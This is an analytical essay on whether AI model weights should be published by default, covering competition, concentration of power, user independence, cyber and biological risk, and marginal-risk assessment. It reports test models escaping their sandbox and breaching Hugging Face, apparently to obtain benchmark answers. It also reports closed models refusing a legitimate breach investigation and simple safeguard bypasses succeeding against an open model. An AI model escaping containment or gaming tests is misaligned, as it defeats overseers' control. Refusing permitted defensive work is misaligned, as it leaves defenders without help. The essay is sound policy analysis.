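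Many people get larger models from intermediaries, who compress the weights to fit on cheaper hardware. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Other developers adapt models to new tasks, and by August 2025 they had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. None of them had to ask the original developer for a price or a special service.

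The hardest objection is that a developer cannot recover the cost of training a model if competition drives the price down to the cost of running it. For this reason, Nagle and Yue call the existence of highly capable open models a puzzle for economic theory. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will publish frontier models, and perhaps only for a time. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is one response. It requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement before hosting the model, which gives Moonshot some control over the competition that would otherwise push its prices down. A default that applied to every developer might therefore leave buyers with fewer good models, although each would be cheap.

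### The breach of Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights gained an example in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the wider internet. As Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a system that supplies software packages. They then used an unsecured service run by a customer of the cloud company Modal to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find the benchmark's answers.

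According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, which let them run their own code. The agents then collected login credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July.

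Hugging Face needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions after a breach. It first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which refused a large part of the work because the log contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. This let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending any attack data or stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

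People use the Hugging Face case to argue that defenders are at a disadvantage unless they have a capable model that no provider can restrict. They argue that attackers can use models unrestrained by safeguards, while providers block both attackers and defenders because they cannot reliably tell them apart. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) accepts the common criticism that open models lack the guardrails of closed ones, but says the case shows that guardrails can create security problems too.

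The case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct even an expert defender like Hugging Face during an emergency. It also complicates the idea that attackers will favour open weights, because these attackers were closed models being tested by their own developer. But even Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own systems before an attack.

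Providers can also reply that they should vet defenders in advance. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a verification programme that independent researchers can apply to join, with a Defense Access tier that covers incident response and malware analysis. Vetting could solve the problem of refusals for organisations that enrol in time, but an organisation using any hosted model still has to send evidence of its own breach to somebody else. An earlier version of Anthropic's page also required participants to let the company retain data.

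Other evidence about defenders is mixed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on 19 July that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. But K3 was then available only through Moonshot's own service, so his example involves a provider with looser safeguards and is weak evidence about open weights.

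A month earlier, security chiefs and researchers had campaigned for access to Anthropic's most advanced closed models, which the US government had restricted. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that experts from companies including Adobe and Zoom wanted the restrictions lifted because they believed these hurt defenders more than attackers. Defenders evidently value both the strongest closed models and an open one they can fall back on. Brookings also concludes that the United States needs both open and closed models.

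One open model was enough for Hugging Face, so its experience supports keeping at least one capable open-weight model available, and a defender would probably want several in case one failed. It cannot show that every developer should publish model weights, or whether the same models would help attackers more than defenders.

### Does publishing weights spread power?

A few companies control the most capable models, so they can set prices, choose their customers and decide what those customers may do. If they published the weights, other people could run and change the models without permission, and the companies would lose some of that power. More than 1,800 people signed an open letter in October 2023 that called openness the antidote rather than the poison in AI safety. Camille François of Columbia IGP helped draft the letter, and Columbia IGP says the coalition behind it has long seen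 openness as a safeguard against concentrated power.

Longpre and colleagues measured concentration among open models with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure in economics that adds up the squares of all market shares. On a scale from 0 to 1, a monopoly scores 1 and ten developers with equal shares score 0.1. The researchers counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old ones that hardly anyone uses.

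Downloads became much less concentrated after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. Google, Meta and OpenAI had together accounted for 40–60% of downloads, but by 2025 their share was marginal. Hobbyists and online communities took over much of that share, often by adapting Stable Diffusion to particular artistic styles. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% to 37%.

Concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of downloads of models created in the latest year. Longpre and colleagues suggest a cycle in which a new technology first spreads power among many developers, and then the leaders of the next technology concentrate it again. Open release appears to make it easier for newcomers to displace the leaders, but it doesn't guarantee that the market stays dispersed.

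These figures cover only open models, so a hobbyist's share of downloads on Hugging Face doesn't measure the power of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main products nobody can download. On OpenRouter, where Nagle and Yue could compare open and closed models, nearly all the revenue went to the closed ones.

The best-known reply to the case for open release is a 2024 *Nature* paper by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. They examined who controls each component of AI, including models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They accept that open models can offer transparency and be reused and extended. But even when weights are published, anyone who wants to train a large model or serve it to millions of people still needs computing power, data and distribution channels that a few large companies control. Publishing weights may even strengthen a large company,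 which benefits when outsiders improve its models and learn to build with its tools.

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), which West wrote with Kate Brennan and Amba Kak, makes the related argument that firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant by amassing data and computing infrastructure, and that building ever larger models gives an advantage to firms with those resources.

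Distribution has since become more concentrated in one respect. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, acquired Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to the *Journal of Democracy*'s *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026). Nvidia is also among the most prominent corporate supporters of open weights. It has a commercial reason to support them, since everyone who runs an open model needs chips.

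Supporters and critics of open release are concerned with different powers. Publishing weights weakens a developer's control over how people use a finished model and what they pay for it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has sixteen sellers. Widder, Whittaker and West are concerned with who can make the models, and the evidence on that question favours them. Their argument is no reason to keep weights closed, because a closed model leaves both powers with the developer. But a government worried about concentration would also have to deal with computing power and data, whatever default it chose for weights.

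### Independence from providers

Users of a hosted model can suddenly lose access to it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that a US export control directive had suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released days before. It complied by withdrawing both from all customers, as the technology news site DIGIT reported. The models came back on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. An order of that kind could not have switched off a model already running on customers' own machines.

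Open release also makes users less dependent on AI providers. People, companies and governments increasingly rely on AI, and whoever runs a model can withdraw it, change it, raise its price or read what users type. Someone with the weights and suitable hardware can avoid all of this, so publishing weights gives users a form of security that no contract can match. AI Frontiers calls a provider's promise of confidentiality a "parchment" guarantee and contrasts it with the technical assurance of data that never leaves the user's machine. Local models also keep working when a cloud service or the connection to it fails. They avoid the delay of sending data to the cloud and back, which Brookings considers unacceptable for navigating a search-and-rescue drone.

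Open release matters most to people threatened by their own government. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in the *Journal of Democracy* article that dissidents cannot safely use ChatGPT or Claude because the companies can read their requests, governments can demand the records, and spies or dishonest employees can steal them. Paying for a closed model usually takes a bank card, which excludes many people under authoritarian rule. Gladstein says the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists in the past year, including Leopoldo López of Venezuela and Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan. Activists have used AI to build software for organising protests more securely and for communicating when the internet goes down.

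Gladstein writes as an advocate and gives examples rather than data on how many dissidents use open models or how often surveillance of a closed model has led to an arrest. Gladstein also acknowledges that running models locally is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. The privacy comes from running the model oneself. An activist who uses an open model through a hosting company sends that company the same requests a closed model's provider would receive, and may need the same bank card. For now, published weights make this privacy possible mainly for people who can afford a good computer.

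Governments can gain independence from each other in the same way, though with complications. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) notes that an American model attacked an American company, which then defended itself with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Hugging Face depended on Z.AI to make the model but didn't need its permission to keep using it, and neither Z.AI nor the Chinese government could have cut off Hugging Face's copy during the investigation.

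The main reply is that open release leaves users dependent on whoever trains the next model. *Open-Access AI* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which was a large improvement on Llama 2 but which even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have built from Llama 2's weights. Building a successor with a new architecture requires the training data and another expensive training run. By contrast, Apple could build its own operating system on open source software because it had the source code.

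Nobel and colleagues therefore describe users of open weights as dependent on the original developer for any substantial update. A hospital that downloaded Llama 2 still has it but cannot make Meta release a newer model. Competition reduces this dependence as long as some developer keeps releasing weights, because a user disappointed by Meta can switch to Alibaba or Moonshot. To be fully independent, a country would need to train its own models, and most countries lack the computing power.

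Even so, the remaining dependence is milder. When a developer stops publishing, its users keep a working model that gradually falls behind, and they have time to find a replacement. This benefits a hospital or an activist because each needs only one model good enough for the job.

### From many releases to a default

The arguments from price and independence call for enough good open models that sellers compete and users have alternatives. Once those models exist, another release adds less to competition or choice. Neither argument requires OpenAI or Anthropic to publish its best model while several Chinese developers keep publishing theirs, though both would become more urgent if the Chinese releases stopped.

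Defence is a more demanding use of open models. The open model a company used against an attack in 2026 may be useless against the attackers of 2028, so defenders need some open models to keep pace with the frontier, though they don't need every model to be open. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, except when they want to study a particular closed model such as Claude, because they can't learn what is happening inside it from another developer's weights.

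Only the argument about power applies fully to the strongest models. Companies that publish last year's models but withhold this year's keep the advantage that open release is meant to remove. AI Frontiers makes this argument when it warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses have to rent their most important tools from a handful of firms. But this argument also has the weakest evidence that publishing weights would achieve its purpose, because the advantage depends so heavily on computing power.

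One argument for making openness the default is that nobody can predict which releases will turn out to matter. Z.AI did not publish GLM-5.2 to help Hugging Face investigate OpenAI's models, and the creators of Stable Diffusion could not have listed the thousands of adaptations that followed. A developer that decides case by case will tend to count the risks it can imagine and its own lost revenue, and to overlook benefits to strangers who do not yet know they will need the model. A default of openness corrects for that bias without requiring anyone to foresee the benefits.

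The harms of release are also uncertain. A developer cannot foresee every misuse, and it cannot take the weights back when one comes to light. Experience with similar models limits how bad the surprise is likely to be for a model well behind the frontier, but there is less experience to go on when a model can do something new. Tse and colleagues list many of the same benefits but conclude that these cannot by themselves settle whether a developer should release any particular frontier model.

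## What is the case against open release by default?

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its means of dealing with misuse. People who oppose an open default can accept that most releases do little harm. They object to making publication routine when some models can help with serious attacks, because a mistaken release cannot be undone.

It is possible to oppose open release by default without wanting to ban open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He would instead require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

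### What a developer gives up

Suppose a criminal asks a hosted model to help break into a company's network. The requests pass through the provider's servers, where automated filters can flag them. Once the provider notices the requests, it can block the answers, close the account and look for other accounts that behave the same way. If the criminal has found a wording that gets past the filters, the provider can change the filters, which also stops the next person who tries that wording. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

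Only the user sees the requests made to a downloaded copy of a model. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source, so it may never learn that its model played a part. The developer also cannot stop a criminal by closing an account, and the criminal has no reason to install a corrected version. The lack of a central fix also harms honest users. When many products run on a few open models, a flaw in one model can make many products fail in the same way, and no single company can repair them all.

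Publishing the weights also makes it hard to label what a model produces. The provider of a hosted image generator can attach a record of origin to every picture, or add a hidden watermark that software can detect. Someone running a local copy can leave these out. Tse and colleagues expect this to make fake images harder for fact-checkers to recognise and for investigators to trace. It also makes the labels on closed models' output less useful, because a picture without a label may have come from an open model.

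People who run a model themselves can also remove its safeguards, so preventing misuse becomes the job of whoever runs the copy. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists the tasks an organisation takes on when it runs that model, including access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing. A criminal gang that runs the model will not do this work, though an organisation such as a bank can.

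Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer planning to publish its model's weights should take extra precautions at a lower capability level than one planning to host its model. Their argument depends on the controls on hosted models working.

### Sexual imagery made without consent

The evidence differs by type of harm. People already use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Most evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks comes from tests of what models can do, and the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons is still a projection.

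The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the use of AI for intimate imagery, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but says systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Open image models suit this abuse because many run on a home computer, where no provider can refuse the request or report the user. But the evidence doesn't show what share of the abuse involves open models.

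It also has little bearing on whether to publish the next frontier language model. The weights of Stable Diffusion have been public since 2022, and keeping newer models closed would not remove existing copies.

### Tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It published its first public comparison of open and closed models in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

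The first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually needed at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

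The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

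The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there would not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. The open models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who expects most attempts to fail may care more about price than about using a model whose skills are a few months behind.

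There is less evidence about actual attacks. Bengio and colleagues, relying on security analyses by AI companies, report that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyber operations. The companies' analyses cannot cover downloaded models, so the shortage of reported attacks with open models is weak evidence that attackers avoid them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI concluded that the best open models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6.

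The research group Epoch AI compares models by combining many tests into one index. It found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months on general ability since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI researcher Alexander Barry applied a similar index to hacking and examined Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
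|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, several open models | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The most recent figure, from December, measures general ability, so it does not show that the gap in hacking has shrunk to three months. Barry's estimate does not show that the gap has widened since July either, because Barry and AISI used different tests. In April 2026, AISI also recorded some of the largest jumps in ability it had seen, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jumps.

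The case for restriction is weaker when other developers soon release equally capable models. Suppose a government forbids its companies to publish their strongest models, and developers abroad publish equally capable ones five months later. The rule has delayed public access by five months, during which the country's own researchers and businesses also went without the weights. If the developers abroad had taken three years, the delay would have been three years. Restricting a model that only matches those already available would achieve even less, because its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do, would be small.

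But defenders also have only those five months to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such a period. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing the model to everyone. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After a vulnerability is found, somebody must still write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it. Organisations outside the programme have to wait for those repairs or find the flaws in their own systems with weaker tools.

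A lag of a few months can be worth having if defenders use the time, but it would be hard to justify a permanent restriction on that basis. The length of the lag depends partly on policy. Amodei attributes some of China's progress to distillation, and wants the US government to act against it and tighten chip export controls.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without releasing its weights. Baptista and Chen reported that it planned to publish them in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected partners tested the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. The weights therefore became public around the end of August, about a month before Anthropic published its report on 29 September.

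Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Concordia had worked with Z.ai on a risk framework, so Wagner was not an independent observer. Z.ai also said that it would limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. It can enforce that limit on its own service but not on downloaded copies.

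Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, quotes Z.ai as saying that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the further training a developer does after the first and largest stage. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried to improve them in the same way. Testing a model before release measures what it can do at that point and may miss what others could later train it to do.

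Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on two benchmarks, using isolated environments and targets set up for the purpose. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main figures. In ExploitBench, a model must turn a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a complete working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In the other benchmark, a model must seize full control of an open source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Anthropic treats the move from zero as crossing a threshold.

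Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Both models failed about seven times in eight on ExploitBench, though an attacker who can make many attempts may need only one success. The near tie may not extend to hacking in general. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

In a separate trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is the most alarming result in the report, though it comes from one researcher testing one browser.

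Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways to bypass each model's safeguards. In simulated tests, these worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time and never on the safeguarded Claude models. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Anthropic also screens requests to its hosted models with separate automated systems. But a criminal would face the same difference, since nobody can force such screening onto a downloaded copy. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, and acknowledge that defenders can use it too.

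Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers or governments come to see open models as dangerous. Even before the report came out, some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that banning American companies from using open models would shield US developers from competition, and that this had never been the goal.

Other testers' findings support much of the report's account of what the model can do. CAISI had published an assessment on 17 September that found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec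 (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Irregular also found evidence that memorisation may inflate such scores. In another test, it planted flaws in open source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorised during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice a change without properly analysing the program. Closed models do this too, so memorisation affects estimates of a model's ability more than comparisons between models. It could also inflate results on benchmarks like ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. It less easily explains the results of the browser trial, where the flaws were new.

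Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) collects replies from coverage in MIT Technology Review. They discuss openness in general and do not address the test results. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to build more open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues that open models prevent a mass concentration of power. Other experts compare open models to Linux, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs.

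The Linux comparison doesn't address Anthropic's concern that people will use GLM-5.3 to attack other software. Outsiders may well find faults in the model itself, but a better model is more dangerous when used this way. Seger's argument is harder to dismiss because Seger accepts that open models carry risks and weighs them against a larger danger. Vonk, who often argues for running models on one's own machine, accepts that the independence he values also makes GLM-5.3 useful to an attacker.

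### Who gains more in a cyberattack?

Amodei thinks broad access to AI is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Technology companies argued in their open letter of July 2026 that it helps defenders more.

Defenders have some advantages. A company knows its own systems and can search its code for flaws before selling it. Once it fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the fix is safe from attacks that depend on that flaw. Cheap open models let smaller companies do this work, and Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that scans code for weaknesses, alongside GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that GLM-5.3 could be a great help to companies trying to secure their systems.

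The same low prices help attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers worried after the release of GLM-5.2 that it would make hacking cheaper and easier to automate. An attacker needs only one flaw that a victim has not fixed, and many organisations are slow to install updates. Both sides get a new public model on the same day, but the attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while the defender still has to write and distribute a fix.

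Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Broad access could make software safer over several years, as companies fix old flaws, but still make the first months after a powerful release more dangerous. Project Glasswing is evidence for giving defenders a head start, since its participants worked before attackers had similar models. The Hugging Face breach is evidence for letting defenders run a model that no provider can restrict. Neither case shows whether a public release causes more attacks than it prevents. Measuring that would require comparing the flaws people fix because of a model with those they exploit because of it.

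### Biological weapons

Amodei expects attackers to have a much greater advantage in biology. He says a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. Developing, testing, manufacturing and administering a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a software patch.

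According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform experts with doctorates in tests of answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

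Open models are not far behind closed ones. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found the open model GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in biology and hacking, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either research or weapons.

None of this shows that a novice with an open model could make a weapon. Even if the model answers questions well, the novice would still have to obtain materials and carry out delicate work by hand. A company's inability to rule out a danger also does not show that the danger exists. A more direct test would compare people with and without a model's help as they attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. Amodei offers no such trial in support of the warning, and says that rigorous testing before release should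 settle the question.

Even so, the difference in timing makes the case for caution stronger in biology than in computer security. If defence takes years, a lead of four to seven months gives little protection, and delaying a release would mostly postpone the danger. Developers would have to keep the capability out of published models altogether, perhaps by removing dangerous knowledge before release. The benefit of broad access is also less obvious, because relatively few laboratories develop vaccines, whereas almost every organisation with a computer has to defend it. A provider could vet those laboratories and give them access to a closed model. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the models make biological weapons easier to produce, and the evidence on that is limited.

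### Closed models also fail, and large open ones cost money

Supporters of open release reply that closed models do not guarantee safety. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* notes that Anthropic and independent researchers also disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking outside systems. Criminals also misuse hosted models. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

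This reply refutes any claim that closed models are safe, but the case against an open default depends only on the weaker claim that their developers can respond. A company holding the only copies of a model can shut it down when something goes wrong, provided it notices. That condition mattered in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did not publicly identify the models as its own until eight days after the attack ended. The power to intervene is still an advantage of closed models, but opponents of open release cannot assume that companies will use it in time.

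A second reply is that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that, as Tse and colleagues observe, the risk lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. But security researchers also worry about smaller models such as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.

Attackers who can't afford the hardware to run an open model can also rent access from a hosting company, but that company can watch for abuse and close accounts. The cost of hardware therefore pushes poorer attackers back toward services that could choose to stop them. It offers little protection against governments and large criminal groups, which can afford to run the models themselves.

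## Who should bear the burden of proof?

A criminal court acquits a defendant when the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt about guilt. A drug regulator keeps a medicine off the market when the evidence leaves as much doubt about its safety. The outcomes differ because the burden of proof is on the prosecutor in the first case and on the manufacturer in the second.

A default for releasing AI models works the same way. If strong evidence shows that publishing a model's weights would be harmless or disastrous, people who start from different defaults should reach the same decision. If the evidence is weak, the decision depends on the default.

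Whoever sets a default also has to set a standard of proof, the amount of evidence needed to override the default. A government that presumes in favour of release might restrict a model on modest evidence of danger, or only when the danger is nearly certain.

The burden of proof can also be impossible to meet. Outsiders who must prove a model dangerous before its release lack the means, because only the developer and the testers it chooses can examine the weights. If the developer must instead prove the model safe, it would have to rule out every misuse, which no set of tests can do.

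### Release, caution or neither

AI Frontiers presumes in favour of release. It would allow a restriction only if the evidence for it met a minimum threshold of confidence, which a speculative forecast of catastrophe would not meet. Many technology companies took a similar position in an open letter in July 2026. In 2024, the US telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights.

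This presumption is compatible with mandatory testing. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a rule that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for publishing. Such a rule would give outsiders some of the evidence they need to challenge a release, but they would still bear the burden of proof.

A presumption of caution puts the initial burden on the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that nobody should release an open-weight model without evaluating its risks, including what people could do with it after removing its safeguards. Some members of the US Congress have gone further and proposed licensing the open release of frontier models only when their risk is low.

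Tse and colleagues make the burden depend on a model's ability. They want the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open model that would surpass the best closed ones, but only a simplified evaluation for a model well behind the frontier. They would suspend the release of any model that crossed a "red line", such as a specified level of ability to help with biological weapons.

Others reject any general presumption. In April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, brought together experts from AI companies, universities and campaign groups. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), 18 signatories agreed that developers should weigh the added risks and added benefits of each model, and apply "precautionary friction", such as a slower release, to a select few models. The signatories included Irene Solaiman and Elizabeth Seger,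 who have both written extensively on open release.

The group knew of no compelling evidence that a major AI company had published an open model it clearly should have withheld. It called this judgement tentative because nobody yet had a good way to assess a model's overall effects.

Deciding case by case still requires a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions depend on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate, which is a value judgement. They also observe that a few companies have made most of the decisions so far. A company may publish its model unless a law forbids it, and may withhold it for any reason. Without an agreed presumption, companies tend to settle doubtful cases according to their own interests, which favour publishing at Moonshot and withholding at OpenAI.

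### Measuring what a release adds

All three approaches need a way to estimate the risk of a release. The most influential comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors included academics and staff of organisations with a stake in open models, among them Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted a technique from computer security to estimate a release's marginal risk, or what it adds to existing dangers. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and follows six steps:

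1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before they had AI, for example.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences. The comparison can be with a search engine, older software or a closed model whose safeguards may themselves fail.
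5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for one of them, finding software flaws to attack, and knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and defenders could use the same tools to find them first.

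The researchers judged that open models added considerable risk for sexual imagery made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one automated account on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open image models let people with little skill depict a specific person. Because nobody could recall those models, the researchers thought it more practical to act against people who shared the images or shared models built to make them.

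The sixth step shows when a conclusion no longer holds. The low estimate for software flaws relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption was safe by September 2026, when Anthropic reported its browser trial of GLM-5.3.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that the studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, but not that the studies were wrong or that the risks were small. Someone who presumes in favour of release will see this as a reason to keep publishing, while someone who presumes in favour of caution will conclude that developers have not done the necessary work.

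The method spread quickly. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. It cited early studies in which people with a 2023 chatbot found information about biological weapons at about the same rate as people with only the internet. The 2026 edition endorses the method less strongly, calling marginal risk "one approach" and stressing how hard it is to estimate a system's effects on society.

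Kapoor and colleagues had limited the method's scope from the start. It cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also assesses only the risks of releasing a model, so somebody still has to weigh them against the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding it.

### Many small steps

An assessment of marginal risk compares a new model with what is already available. Once a developer releases that model, it becomes part of the baseline for the next assessment. If each of ten successive releases increased the risk by 10%, every assessor could reasonably call the increase small, but the risk would end up at 2.6 times its original level. The first *International AI Safety Report* called this a "boiling frog" scenario.

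Open release makes the problem worse because any rise in the baseline is permanent. If a company withdraws a dangerous closed model, later assessors can leave it out of the comparison, but an open model cannot be withdrawn, so it stays in. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using earlier open models to justify releasing the next one, calling this a "slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

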